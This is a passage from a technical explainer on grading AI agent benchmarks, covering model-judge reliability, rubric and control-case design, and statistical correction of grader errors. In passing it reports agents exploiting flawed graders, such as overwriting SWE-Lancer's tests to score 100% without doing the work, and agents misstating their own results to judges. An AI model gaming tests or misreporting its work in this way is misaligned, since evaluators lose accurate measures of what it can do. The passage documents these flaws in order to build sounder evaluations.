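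Some early rubrics also deducted points several times for one mistake. In one task, an agent had to find which member of two bands had the longest surname, then report that person's net worth. It chose Timberlake instead of Kirkpatrick. The improved judge deducts points for the wrong name but not again for reporting the wrong person's net worth, although the outcome still counts as a failure. It also writes the rubric before seeing the attempt, because a model that saw the attempt while writing the rubric tended to fit the criteria to what the agent had done.

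*Stronger models.* Changing only the model in WebVoyager's judge, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2, mostly made the judge stricter. On the in-house set, the share of failures it wrongly passed fell from 45% to 10%, but the share of successes it wrongly failed rose from 24% to 44%. Kappa rose only from 0.31 to 0.43.

Rosset and colleagues conclude that their judge agrees with people as often as people agree with each other. For outcomes, this conclusion depends on labels that the outside annotators gave after reading the judge's verdict and reasons. Before they read these, kappa was 0.39 between the judge and the annotators, compared with 0.57 between the annotators. The in-house comparison has a different weakness, because the designers used the attempts in it to develop the judge.

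The annotators changed 34 outcome verdicts (16.6%) after seeing the judge's reasons, 31 of them from success to failure. Some may have deferred to a confident explanation, but others had missed real errors. In one case, the agent had to find the cheapest used Porsche that met certain conditions, and the judge found a cheaper one in the agent's search results.

Expert labels can be too lenient as well. Rosset and colleagues had an expert re-examine 30 attempts that AgentRewardBench's annotators had labelled successful, and the expert considered 8 of them failures. In one, the agent was asked to open the item pictured in a desktop screenshot but opened one with a phone screenshot. The sample is small and reflects one expert's reading of stricter guidelines, so the true share could plausibly be between 14% and 44%. If many of these labels are wrong, AgentRewardBench overrated lenient judges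 and counted some strict judges' correct verdicts as errors.

### From whole attempts to single criteria

PaperBench (Starace et al.) compared its judge, running on o3-mini, with human graders on individual criteria. Both graded partial reproductions of five papers, and their verdicts matched on 83% of criteria on average. The judge cost about $66 per submission, whereas an expert needed tens of hours. PaperBench acknowledges that the judge is less accurate than an expert and can give different verdicts on the same work.

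Later benchmarks for judges cover more kinds of work. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) has 2,458 human-labelled verdicts on research reports and coding transcripts. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) extends AgentRewardBench's approach to agents that operate phones.

### Biases in model judges

A judge that compares two answers may favour whichever it reads first. Evaluators can detect this by swapping the order. Most rubric judges grade one piece of work at a time, so this bias can't arise, but the order of the material they read could still affect the grade. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, always presents the task, the reference solution and the answer in the same order. This treats every answer alike, but it doesn't show that the order has no effect.

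*Length.* Judges may mistake a long answer for a thorough one. A rubric limits this by giving credit only for listed points, although a longer answer has more chances to include them. Judges may also overlook the part that matters when the evidence is long. When Lù and colleagues gave a GPT-4o mini judge both a screenshot and a text description of the final page, 62.1% of its passing grades were correct, slightly below the 64.5% with the screenshot alone.

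A judge may prefer work from models like itself. Lù and colleagues' results allow a rough check, since GPT-4o was both a judge and one of the agents. On WebArena, the GPT-4o judge overstated the GPT-4o agent's success rate by 8 points and the Qwen2.5-VL agent's by 19. On a set of office tasks, it understated the GPT-4o agent's rate by 7 points. These results show no sign of favouritism, but they cover only a few hundred attempts with older models, and a preference could be stronger for written reports, where style matters more. BenGER hides the origin of each answer from the judge and compares the judge's grades with those of five other judges and of human graders.

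Judges of browsing sessions often accept an agent's account of its own work, as did the judges Advani studied on τ²-bench. In one of Lù and colleagues' cases, the user asked the agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a character on the box. The agent put the right cereal in the cart and stopped without buying it, but the judge wrote that it had "successfully identified and purchased" the cereal. The Universal Verifier counters this by scoring each criterion with and without the screenshots and investigating any difference. The screenshots take precedence when they contradict the agent.

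WebArena's judge made even simpler mistakes. One question asked how long it would take to walk from MIT to Harvard and then drive to the airport. The right answer was 63 minutes, but the judge accepted an agent's answer of 45 minutes for the walk and 8 for the drive, a total of 53. Zhu and colleagues also found that the judge accepted blank replies to questions whose reference answer was "N/A", so an agent could pass them by doing nothing. A script that added up the times and rejected empty replies would have caught both errors. Anthropic advises using scripts wherever they can do the job and model judges for the rest.

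### Human graders disagree too

Human judgments are an imperfect standard for evaluating a model judge. The two annotators who graded Rosset and colleagues' browsing attempts agreed on only 79.6% of outcome verdicts and 72.8% of process verdicts. It would make little sense to require a model to agree with either annotator more often than they agree with each other.

This objection is weaker where experts can settle their differences. The bankers disagreed on 7.9% of criteria, and a senior reviewer resolved each disagreement. One banker was wrong each time, so the average banker erred on about 4% of criteria, plus any on which the reviewer overruled both. Gandalf's error rate of 9.2% was therefore probably about twice that of a single banker.

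Human graders can also be biased, as the annotators' leniency towards browsing agents shows. A model judge's bias can distort a benchmark's results more, because the same judge normally grades every attempt.

Disagreement between experts may also mean that a criterion is vague. Anthropic considers a task good if two experts would independently reach the same verdict. "The memo is clear" would probably fail that test, while "the memo states the valuation and the growth rate behind it" would probably pass, although it covers less of what makes a memo clear. When experts can't agree on a more precise criterion, evaluators can report how several graders split, or ask graders which of two pieces of work they prefer, as in GDPval.

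## Designing an outcome grader and testing it before use

Designers could have caught many of the errors described so far before running any agent, by writing down what success meant and then testing the grader on attempts whose correct verdict they already knew.

### From an ability to a grader

The first step in designing an outcome grader is to define the ability being tested narrowly enough to exclude some behavior. "Customer service" is too broad to build a task from. "Changes reservations as customers ask, within the airline's rules" is better because it implies that some tasks should involve requests the rules forbid. Evaluations need both tasks where the model should act and tasks where it should not. When Anthropic built an evaluation of web search for its chatbot, it added questions the model should answer from memory, because testing only whether the model searches when it should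 could lead developers to build one that searches for almost everything. For a first set, Anthropic recommends 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures.

The designer then writes down what counts as completing the task. Suppose a customer is booked on the Seattle flight of 20 May, wants to travel on the morning of the 22nd instead, and asks what the change will cost. The agent has completed the task if the reservation shows a morning flight on the 22nd, the customer knew the price and agreed to it before paying, and nothing else in the account has changed. Two airline employees might still disagree about whether a flight that leaves at 11:40 and lands in the afternoon is a morning flight, so the request should say "leaving before noon".

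The designer next lists the acceptable end states. If two flights leave that morning and the customer has two cards on file, the agent could book either flight and charge either card, which gives four acceptable combinations. The designer can accept all four, or shorten the list by having the customer ask for the cheapest flight and name a card.

A designer who copies the target from a single recorded solution will include choices that don't matter, such as which seat was chosen. *Back to Basics* (Pham-Dinh, Ishmam and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem in MiniWeb, a set of 65 synthetic websites with 369 tasks. A person performed each task while a tool recorded the browser's requests. The person then marked the values that the instruction specified as fixed and the other checks as advisory.

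The designer can now choose the least subjective grader that recognises every state on the list. A database query is enough for the reservation and the payment. A string match is less subjective than a model judge but too rigid for a free-text reply. *Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability* (Poeltl, Yen and colleagues, 2026) divides grading this way in its benchmark, MBABench-2.0. Fixed rules grade 20 of the 129 criteria, and a model judge grades the other 109, partly because acceptable layouts vary. For example, a number's unit label may be one to three cells away from the number.

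Finally, the designer states in the task everything the grader requires.

### How much to tell the agent

Stating every requirement protects agents from arbitrary failures, but it can also reveal what the task is meant to test. If the Seattle customer's message included a reminder to check the fare rules, the task would no longer measure whether the agent checks them unprompted. The team that repaired SWE-Bench Pro discarded some tasks because a fair description would have revealed the solution.

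Fully specifying a task may also make it unlike real work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes self-contained, well-specified tasks, designed to be fair both to agents and to the people METR pays to attempt them. METR acknowledges this makes them much "cleaner" than most jobs, which draw on earlier conversations and unwritten knowledge. It also found that agents did worse on messier tasks. A score on clean tasks therefore probably overstates how well an agent would handle an ordinary assignment.

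Designers can avoid much of this conflict by treating arbitrary details differently from requirements that test the ability. The task should state any file path, unit or rounding rule that exists only in the grader. Other requirements can stay unstated if they are *reasonably inferable*, meaning that a competent person with the agent's instructions, files and policies would meet them without seeing the grader. For example, the task shouldn't need to tell an agent that is moving a flight to leave the customer's other bookings alone.

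MBABench-2.0 applies this idea to financial models that agents build from scratch. Firms differ on whether they show costs as negative numbers and whether they put negatives in parentheses. Each agent therefore receives a short document of house standards, as a new employee would, but does not see the rubric.

A hidden criterion can still be hard to defend. One task requires a day-by-day model of a company's finances over ten years and answers to 130 questions. Only one agent, Claude Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's Cowork product, answered all 130 correctly. It still failed the task, partly because it had fixed the dates and the ten-year period in the workbook, so anyone who wanted a later start would have to edit the model by hand. Of the 14 agents running in commercial or open-source software, 11 failed the same criterion.

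Experienced modellers may consider an adjustable timeline a basic feature, in which case these failures show a common weakness in agents. But if many good modellers would also have built exactly the ten years requested, the grader is testing for a preference that the task didn't state. A few professionals could settle this by attempting the task without seeing the rubric, but Poeltl and colleagues report no human baseline.

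### Keeping format out of the score for substance

Some agents will get the answer format wrong even when the task states it. This problem is reduced by a submission tool, a function that the agent calls to hand in its result. The tool has a named field for each part of the result, such as the flight, the date and the price of the change, so the grader doesn't have to search for the answer in prose.

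The submission tool should also let an agent decline the task. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) cites researchers at the UK AI Security Institute who audited 6,390 transcripts and found that one model had used the submission tool to refuse roughly 30% of tasks. Refusals look like wrong answers unless the evaluator records them separately.

The tool's parser should accept any expression with only one plausible meaning, so "$18", "18.00" and "eighteen dollars" all count as the same price. It should reject "05/06", which could be a date in May or June, because guessing the month could produce a false pass or a false fail.

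When the parser rejects a submission, the evaluator can let the agent repair it once. The error message should describe only the required format, for example that dates must look like 2026-05-22. If it hinted at whether the answer was right, agents could use it to search for the answer. The evaluator keeps both submissions and separately reports a format-failure rate, the share of submissions that the parser rejected.

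The following invented results for two agents, with 100 attempts each, show why the separate rate matters.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts with correct content, in any readable form | 80 | 65 |
| First submissions with a format error | 30 | 2 |
| Passes if only the first submission counts | 56 | 64 |
| Submissions with a format error after one repair | 5 | 0 |
| Passes after one repair | 76 | 65 |

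A strict grader would rank agent B first, by 64 to 56, but a person who read the answers would put agent A ahead by 15 points. Agent A's answers about flights are more often right, but it often fills in the form badly, and it usually corrects the form when the software points out the error. An airline should therefore prefer agent A if its booking software returns error messages, but agent B will serve more customers if the software drops malformed records. Agent A's developer also learns that formatting is the easiest thing to improve, which the strict scores would not show.

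### Partial credit and thresholds

The best agent on MBABench-2.0 passes only 16% of the tasks and many agents pass none, so the pass rate can't rank the weaker agents. Poeltl and colleagues therefore also report a score, the weighted share of criteria that an attempt meets.

This score starts from a high floor. An agent that handed back the input workbook unchanged would generally score around 50%, because many criteria concern structure and layout that the workbook already has. If S₀ is the score of an attempt that does nothing, an evaluator can rescale a score S to show how much the agent added:

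S′ = (S − S₀) / (1 − S₀)

Claude Fable 5.1, running in Claude Code, averaged 90.1% at its highest reasoning effort and 86.9% at its lowest. Rescaling the scores so that 50% counts as zero gives 80.2% and 73.8%, which doubles the gap from 3.2 points to 6.4. The rescaled score still does not measure the share of workbooks that a bank could use.

The threshold for a pass should also allow for the grader's own errors. On real attempts, the MBABench-2.0 judge wrongly rejected 1.82% of the criteria that a workbook satisfied. That sounds negligible, but if the errors are independent, a perfect workbook would clear all 109 judged criteria with a probability of only

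(1 − 0.0182)¹⁰⁹ ≈ 0.14

Poeltl and colleagues sort the criteria into four levels of importance and allow one violation at the top level and two, three and two at the successive levels below. All answers to the task's questions must be correct. They calculate that a perfect workbook passes this rule 94.6% of the time. Workbooks with real faults can also pass, especially because the judge misses some violations, so Poeltl and colleagues advise treating the pass rate as an upper bound on the share of acceptable workbooks.

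Graders that use numerical thresholds need particular care with scores exactly at the threshold. METR's time-horizon benchmark estimates how long a task can be, in human working time, before an agent's chance of completing it falls to half. Some of its tasks failed agents for stopping exactly at the stated score, and Anthropic reports that this error penalised models like Claude.

A grader that requires more than the stated target can change rankings, because agents differ in how readily they stop. *OWE-Bench* (2026) gave agents engineering tasks with time limits of very different lengths. The two GPT models worked up to the limit, while Claude Fable 5.2 used 82% to 88% of the available time and Claude Opus 5.5 used 60% to 75%. This evidence is indirect, because a time limit is not a target score, but such a grader would probably lower the Claude models' scores more than the GPT models' scores.

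In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR reports changing the definitions of 40 tasks and removing 15 from the benchmark, which had contained 170. It usually did so because the descriptions were confusing, agents could easily cheat, or the scoring had errors. METR does not say how many tasks had mismatched thresholds. GPT-5's estimated time horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes with the new version, but METR also added 73 tasks, so the increase can't be attributed to the repairs alone.

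### Trying the grader on known attempts

A control case is an attempt whose correct verdict the designer knows in advance. For the Seattle task, a basic set might look like this:

| Control case | Correct verdict | Likely cause of a wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The reference solution | Pass | The task is impossible or the grader has a bug |
| An agent that does nothing | Fail | The starting state already meets the target |
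| A random change to the booking | Fail | The target is too easy to hit by chance |
| The right date, but an afternoon flight | Fail | The grader doesn't check the time |
| The right flight, but with a second reservation cancelled | Fail | The grader ignores the rest of the account |
| The other morning flight, where either is acceptable | Pass | The list of end states is too short |

The afternoon flight and the cancelled reservation are near misses, attempts that meet every requirement except one. Testing a grader requires at least one near miss for each requirement, because an attempt with the wrong departure time doesn't show whether the grader checks payment. If the task has a numerical threshold, the tests must also include an attempt whose result exactly equals the threshold, a check that would have exposed METR's error.

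The empty attempt is the cheapest control, as it requires no model at all. Pham-Dinh and colleagues built it into the system that generates their training data, which keeps an attempt only if

κ(s₀) = 0 and κ(s_T) = 1

Here κ is the check, s₀ is the starting state and s_T is the final state. The check has to fail before the agent acts and pass afterwards. τ-bench's airline tasks break this rule whenever the correct response is a refusal.

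It helps if someone who has not seen the reference solution writes the alternative solutions, because the author of the reference solution will tend to think of small variations on it. Trial runs with real agents can reveal further problems. Zhu and colleagues recommend looking for odd patterns, such as agents that always fail easy tasks, which may be impossible, or that succeed only on hard ones, which may have shortcuts. Anthropic adds that when a leading model fails all 100 attempts at a task, the task is more often broken than too hard.

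### From constructed cases to real attempts

Two teams tested their graders on constructed cases and then on real agents' attempts, for which people supplied the correct verdicts. All three graders did worse on the real attempts.

| Grader | Accuracy on constructed cases | Accuracy on real attempts |
|---|---|---|
| MiniWeb, checks on browser requests | 98.9% | 88.9% |
| MiniWeb, model judge | 98.2% | 92.2% |
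| MBABench-2.0, model judge | 98.2% | 96.4% |

For MiniWeb, Pham-Dinh and colleagues took 183 recordings of people completing the tasks. They made two failing versions of each recording, one cut off just before the last required step and one with no actions at all, for a total of 549 cases. Both graders rejected every empty attempt, and each accepted 6 of the 182 shortened recordings. The request checks accepted all 183 complete recordings.

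That last result was guaranteed because the team had already left out 119 recordings that the request checks rejected, along with 67 that were out of date. Many of the 119 were rightly excluded, for example because the recorder had missed a form submission. But if the checks had wrongly failed a correct solution, leaving out the rejected recordings would have removed the evidence of that error.

To test the graders on agents' work, a person labelled 120 attempts without seeing either grader's verdict. With the sample weighted to represent all 3,759 attempts, the request checks were right 88.9% of the time (95% interval 81.0% to 94.8%). The published counts imply that the checks wrongly failed about 11% of attempts and wrongly passed less than 1%. They were therefore noticeably too strict in use, although they had seemed slightly too lenient on the constructed cases, where all six of their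 errors were false passes.

The size of this reversal is uncertain. Of 30 attempts that both graders had failed, the person judged three to be successes, and those three account for more than half of the estimated false fails. The audit also used an earlier version of the tasks, before the team fixed faults that the audit exposed in eight of them.

Poeltl and colleagues tested their judge one criterion at a time. For each of the 109 criteria, they adapted a finished workbook into two examples, one clean and one with a deliberate violation that was unambiguous but not trivial to find. The judge graded every example three times. It wrongly rejected a clean example in 1 of 327 verdicts and missed the violation in 11 of 327.

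Experts then graded 12 real workbooks from four agents, which gave 1,152 verdicts to compare with the judge's. The judge now missed 11.1% of violations, up from 3.4%, and wrongly rejected 1.82% of satisfied criteria, up from 0.31%. (Poeltl and colleagues call these wrongful rejections false positives.)

The judge's overall accuracy fell from 98.2% on the constructed examples to 96.4% on the real workbooks, which understates the decline in its performance. Half of the constructed examples contained a violation, whereas the published rates imply that only about a fifth of the criteria in the real workbooks were violated, and this judge grades satisfied criteria more accurately. At its original error rates, it would have been wrong on just under 1% of the real verdicts, but it was wrong on 3.6%.

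Constructed cases are easier to grade than real agent output because each starts from a tidy, correct solution and contains a fault the designer thought of. Agents produce half-finished work, unusual layouts and several faults at once. In one MiniWeb task, the agent had to search a map for coffee, set a minimum rating of four stars and open a particular café. It opened the right café but never set the rating. A test case made by cutting a recording short before its last step can't reproduce this failure, because the missing step is in the middle.

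The complete recordings were also easier for the model judge on MiniWeb to grade, because its reference answers came from those same recordings. An agent may express a correct answer differently from the person who made the recording.

A failed control is good evidence that the grader or the task is faulty, but a pass shows only that the grader handles cases like that one. Designers who have some real attempts at the task can improve the set of controls by adding the attempts that the grader got wrong.

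### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Zhu and colleagues' 43-item checklist covers most of this advice. They based it on 17 widely used benchmarks, earlier reports of flaws and their own experience. Four of the contributors worked at the UK government's AI safety institute, but the checklist is not official guidance.

| Part | Items | What it covers | Result for ten benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task validity | 10 | Working tools, a clean and frozen environment, answers hidden from the agent, proof that the task can be done | 7 had flaws |
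| Outcome validity | 20 | Separate checks for string matching, model judges, software tests, state matching, final answers and quality scores | 7 had flaws |
| Reporting | 13 | Open data and code, the size of known flaws, statistical uncertainty, comparison with baselines | All 10 had limitations |

A benchmark's score on each part of the checklist is the share of applicable items it satisfies. Eight of the ten benchmarks came with no acknowledgment of weaknesses in their design or implementation. This matters because some flaws are unavoidable, and the checklist calls for an estimate of their effect so that readers can allow for it.

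The average can mislead readers who treat it as a grade. SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, left its tests where agents could overwrite them, so an agent could score 100% without doing any of the work. That fault alone makes the score meaningless, however many other items the benchmark satisfies.

Many items also depend on the imagination of the person applying them. One requires the target to include every state a successful attempt could reach. A designer who can't think of another solution will consider this item satisfied, even though a false fail is likely in that case. The item on a judge's accuracy has a similar weakness, because a designer could satisfy it with figures from constructed cases alone.

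Other faults show up only in what agents do. *Automated Transcript Analysis* describes an audit of 168 benchmarks in which the auditing agent found more major issues when it had transcripts as well as the benchmark's materials than when it had the materials alone. On ScienceAgentBench, a set of scientific programming tasks, adding full transcripts raised the share of known flaws that a model found from 83.3% to 91.7%. The benefit was inconsistent on BIXBench, where only transcript summaries were available.

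Zhu and colleagues assessed τ-bench's airline tasks. Kirgis and colleagues later analysed agents' transcripts from these tasks and found errors in 25 of the 50. Nine tasks had inconsistent policies, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had faults in the database or the grading.

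## Measuring and correcting a grader's errors

Testing a grader on attempts whose correct grades are known rarely removes all of its errors. If people also grade a sample of real attempts, an evaluator can estimate how often the grader is wrong and adjust the pass rate accordingly. The adjustment takes one line of arithmetic, but it can make the score less accurate if the error rates come from a sample that doesn't represent the attempts being scored.

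### Estimating the two error rates

Suppose people grade a random sample of 200 attempts without seeing the grader's verdicts, and judge 120 to be successes and 80 to be failures. If the grader passed 108 of the 120 successes, its estimated sensitivity is q₁ = 108/120 = 0.9. If it failed 64 of the 80 failures, its estimated specificity is q₀ = 64/80 = 0.8.

Many evaluators report only raw agreement, which is 172 out of 200 here, or 86%. This figure is misleading when most attempts fail. If an agent succeeds on 10 attempts out of 100, a grader that marks every attempt as a failure agrees with people 90% of the time. The grader above would agree only 81% of the time, on 9 of the successes and 72 of the failures, so the useless grader would score higher on raw agreement. The two error rates make the problem clear, because the useless grader's sensitivity is zero.

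When successes are rare, a pass from a fairly good grader is also weaker evidence of success. The grader above would pass 27 of the 100 attempts, and 18 of those passes would be false. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) gives similar figures for model judges that look for dangerous medical errors. If 1% of cases contained an error, only 25% of the strongest judge's warnings would be correct, compared with 63% if 5% of cases did.

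The estimates also depend on how the evaluator draws the sample. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, used a model to classify whether judges' written explanations supported their verdicts. To check it, a person reviewed all 78 explanations the model had rejected and 42 it had accepted. The person agreed with every acceptance but considered 10 of the rejections wrong, so raw agreement was 91.7%. Accepted explanations made up 35% of this sample but 88.9% of all explanations, and weighting the sample to match raises agreement to 98.6%.

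Sensitivity needs the same weighting. In the sample, the model accepted 42 of the 52 explanations that the person considered good, an unweighted sensitivity of 0.81. Weighting raises it to about 0.98, which may be too high because the person could see the model's verdicts.

### Working back to the true success rate

The formula for the observed pass rate, p = θ·q₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀), rearranges to

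p = (1 − q₀) + θ(q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Subtracting 1 − q₀ from both sides and dividing by q₀ + q₁ − 1 gives the true success rate:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. METR's division of acceptance rates by 0.68 is the special case where q₀ = 1 and q₁ = 0.68.

With p = 0.62, q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.8, the corrected rate is 0.42/0.70 = 0.60. The next table shows how the corrected rate changes if the estimate of q₀ is off by 0.05 and the other values are correct.

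| Agent and grader | q₀ too low by 0.05 | q₀ correct | q₀ too high by 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rate 60%, q₁ = 0.9, q₀ = 0.8 | 57% | 60% | 63% |
| True rate 20%, q₁ = 0.9, q₀ = 0.8 | 14% | 20% | 25% |
| True rate 60%, q₁ = 0.6, q₀ = 0.5 | 20% | 60% | 73% |

A small error in the specificity q₀ moves the estimate in the same direction, by (1 − θ)/(q₀ + q₁ − 1) times the error. A small error in the sensitivity q₁ moves it in the opposite direction, by θ/(q₀ + q₁ − 1) times the error. Specificity therefore matters most for weak agents, whose θ is low, and sensitivity matters most for strong ones.

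Both expressions grow without limit as q₀ + q₁ approaches 1. The quantity q₀ + q₁ − 1, known as Youden's J, is the grader's pass rate on true successes minus its pass rate on true failures. If J is zero, the formula divides by zero and no correction is possible. The model judge that Im tested on τ²-bench had a J of about 0.05, so correction would be impossible if its specificity were 0.03 instead of 0.08.

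### The interval after correction

Lee and colleagues derive an approximate variance for the corrected rate:

Var(θ) = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²·q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ²·q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

Here n is the number of attempts that only the machine grader graded, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of true failures and true successes in the human-graded sample. Suppose the machine grader passes 62% of 1,000 attempts and people grade the separate sample of 200 described above. The corrected rate is 60%, with a 95% interval from about 52% to 68%. The uncorrected interval would be narrower, at 62% plus or minus 3 points, but it would be centered on the wrong value.

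For small samples, Lee and colleagues in effect add one right and one wrong verdict to each human-graded group. In their simulations, the 95% interval then contained the true rate close to 95% of the time, whatever that rate was. The interval that wasn't corrected for the grader's errors almost never contained it, except at the few true rates where false passes and false fails nearly cancel.

They also work out how to divide a fixed number of human grades between failures and successes. When both error rates are low, the interval is shortest if

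m₀ ≈ m₁·(1/p − 1)·√[(1 − q₀)/(1 − q₁)]

For the agent that passes 62% of the time, 200 grades should cover about 93 failures and 107 successes. For an agent with a true success rate of 20%, which this grader would pass 34% of the time, the rule gives 147 failures and 53 successes. Lee and colleagues suggest first getting rough error rates from a small pilot, for example ten attempts of each kind, and then dividing the remaining grades.

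Nobody knows which attempts are true failures until people have graded them. An evaluator could pick attempts that the machine grader marked as failures, but would then have to weight the sample as Li and colleagues did. Otherwise, people would have to grade random attempts until they had found enough true successes and true failures, which takes more grades than the number given by the rule.

Intervals are too narrow when evaluators treat related tasks as independent, or when they check the interval repeatedly and stop testing once it looks decisive. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, simulated eight equally good agents on 400 tasks from 40 software projects. An analysis that ignored the projects found a false difference between agents in 18.8% of simulations, compared with 3.5% for one that grouped tasks by project. In a simulation of repeated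 checking, they recalculated an ordinary 95% interval after every attempt, up to 3,000 attempts, and the interval contained the true rate at every check in only 53.5% of runs.

The machine may not be worth using. Two hundred human grades alone give an estimate of 60% with a margin of 6.8 points, compared with 8 points after correction. Even unlimited machine grades would only reduce the corrected margin to about 6.8. Lee and colleagues show that when sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 0.85 before the corrected estimate can be more precise than human grades alone. At 0.9, it is more precise for true rates between about 17% and 83%, given plenty of machine grades. They tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers, and none was accurate enough. GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough on another benchmark.

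### Error rates that do not transfer

The correction formula is attractive because an evaluator can measure q₀ and q₁ once and reuse them for every agent. Lee and colleagues show that reusing them works even when agents' success rates differ, as long as the grader's verdict depends only on whether the attempt succeeded. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that reusing them can give badly wrong results when that condition doesn't hold.

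Two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered multiple-choice biology questions. The judge, Mistral Large, read each model's reasoning with the final answer removed and graded whether that reasoning led to the right choice. Fiedler then corrected both models' scores using the judge's error rates measured on Qwen alone.

| | Gemma 3 | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 76.6% | 71.8% |
| Judge's sensitivity | 0.75 | 0.99 |
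| Judge's specificity | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| Judge's pass rate | 69.9% | 82.6% |
| Corrected with Qwen's error rates | 24.4% | 57.7% |

Gemma was actually 4.8 points ahead of Qwen, but the raw scores put it 12.7 points behind, and the correction put it 33 points behind (95% interval 19 to 49). The judge rejected about a quarter of Gemma's correct responses but almost none of Qwen's. Applying the judge's error rates on Qwen to Gemma therefore treated Gemma's wrongly rejected responses as real failures, and dividing by a J of 0.38 magnified the mistake. Measuring the error rates separately for each model removed the false confidence, but the interval then ran from −64 to +53 points because the judge's J for Gemma was only 0.09.

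Fiedler recommends comparing J between models before correcting their scores with the same error rates, but finding no significant difference does not guarantee that the shared correction is accurate. On mathematics questions, the difference in J was not statistically significant and the two models were nearly tied, yet the shared correction put Gemma 9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

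When a grader judges agents, its error rates can also vary with the length of an attempt and the number of tool calls in it. Ameur and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of AgentRewardBench, the set of expert-labelled browsing attempts, in which three judges had sensitivities of 0.84 to 0.88 on the shortest third of attempts but only 0.18 to 0.48 on the longest. Ameur and colleagues did not rerun the analysis, and it doesn't show that length itself caused the drop. If the result holds, error rates measured on an agent that takes few steps will be wrong for one that takes many.

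They also derive the size of the resulting bias. If the borrowed rates are q₁ and q₀ but the true rates for this agent are q₁′ and q₀′, the corrected score is off by

[θ(q₁′ − q₁) + (1 − θ)(q₀ − q₀′)] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

If the grader's sensitivity falls from 0.9 to 0.8, an agent with a true rate of 60% gets a corrected score of 51%. In a simulation with four agents, using shared error rates never produced the right ranking in 250 tries.

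One possible fix, which Lee and colleagues suggest, is to estimate separate error rates for short and long responses, but each group then needs its own human grades. Ameur and colleagues divided simulated attempts into 48 groups by length, type of task and tool use. With 600 human grades, the groups that had enough data contained only 21% of the attempts to be graded, rising to 80% with 4,800 human grades.

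### Corrected scores above 100%

Li and colleagues tried the correction on seven model judges that choose the better of two answers. Of 35 corrected values, 30 exceeded 100%, and the highest was 174%. They attribute this to having estimated the error rates on the full set of questions, when most of the values were for easier subsets, such as questions where one answer left out an important condition.

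That cannot be the whole explanation, because five of the seven overall scores also exceeded 100%, and these came from the full set. The more basic problem is that they put the judge's accuracy into the formula in place of p, the share of attempts that the grader passed. The formula uses p to estimate the share that truly succeeded. A judge's accuracy is the share of its verdicts that were right, which they already knew because they had built each pair with a known better answer.

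For example, if a judge is right 90% of the time whichever answer comes first, its accuracy is 0.9, and the formula turns this into (0.9 + 0.9 − 1)/0.8, or 100%. On an easier subset where its accuracy is 0.95, the result is 106%. Li and colleagues rightly advise against using the corrected values as estimates.

In ordinary use, the result exceeds 100% whenever p is greater than q₁ and is negative whenever p is less than 1 − q₀. If an agent almost always succeeds or almost always fails, the result can fall slightly outside the 0–100% range by chance. A result far outside that range means the error rates do not fit the data, and an evaluator who cuts it off at 100% hides this mismatch.

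### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference also combines a few human grades with many machine grades, but it doesn't estimate sensitivity and specificity. It takes the machine's pass rate and subtracts the average amount by which the machine was too generous in the human-graded sample:

θ = p − (machine pass rate in the sample − human pass rate in the sample)

In the sample of 200, the machine passed 124 attempts (62%) and people passed 120 (60%), so the evaluator subtracts 2 percentage points from the machine's pass rate on the other 1,000. A refined version, PPI++, adjusts how much weight the machine's grades get. When those grades are nearly useless, their weight approaches zero and the estimate relies almost entirely on the human grades, so it does not become unstable as the correction formula does.

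Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give variances for these methods. Applied to the example, they give the following margins:

| Method | Approximate 95% margin |
|---|---|
| Correction formula | ±8.0 points |
| 200 human grades alone | ±6.8 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±6.0 points |
| PPI++ | ±5.2 points |

The correction formula does worst because it uses the human grades only to estimate the grader's errors, not to measure the agent's performance directly. The gap can be much larger with a weak grader. On real votes from Chatbot Arena, with fewer than 50 human grades per comparison, Chen and colleagues found that 90% intervals were 76 to 96 points wide with the correction formula and 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++. Even the narrower intervals were too wide to separate models of similar quality.

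The main assumption of prediction-powered inference is that the human-graded attempts are a random sample of the attempts being scored, so each new agent needs its own human grades. Suppose the evaluator instead reuses human grades from an agent whose true success rate is 20%. The grader passes 34% of that agent's attempts, which is 14 points too many. If the new agent's true rate is 60% and the grader passes 62% of its attempts, subtracting 14 points gives an estimate of 48%. The correction formula would still give 60% if the grader's error rates were the same for both agents.

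According to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), most uses of the method in AI evaluation also assume that earlier results do not influence which items people grade. Evaluators can give items unequal chances of human grading if they set and record those probabilities. An attempt that had a one-in-ten chance of human grading then counts ten times as much as one that was certain to be graded by a person. With random samples of this kind, Ameur and colleagues kept the bias below 0.3 points in the same four-agent simulation where shared error rates had failed.

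Random sampling does not make every estimate accurate. In Fiedler's biology comparison, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but estimated its lead at 15 points instead of 5, and its interval excluded the true gap.

### When the human labels are in dispute

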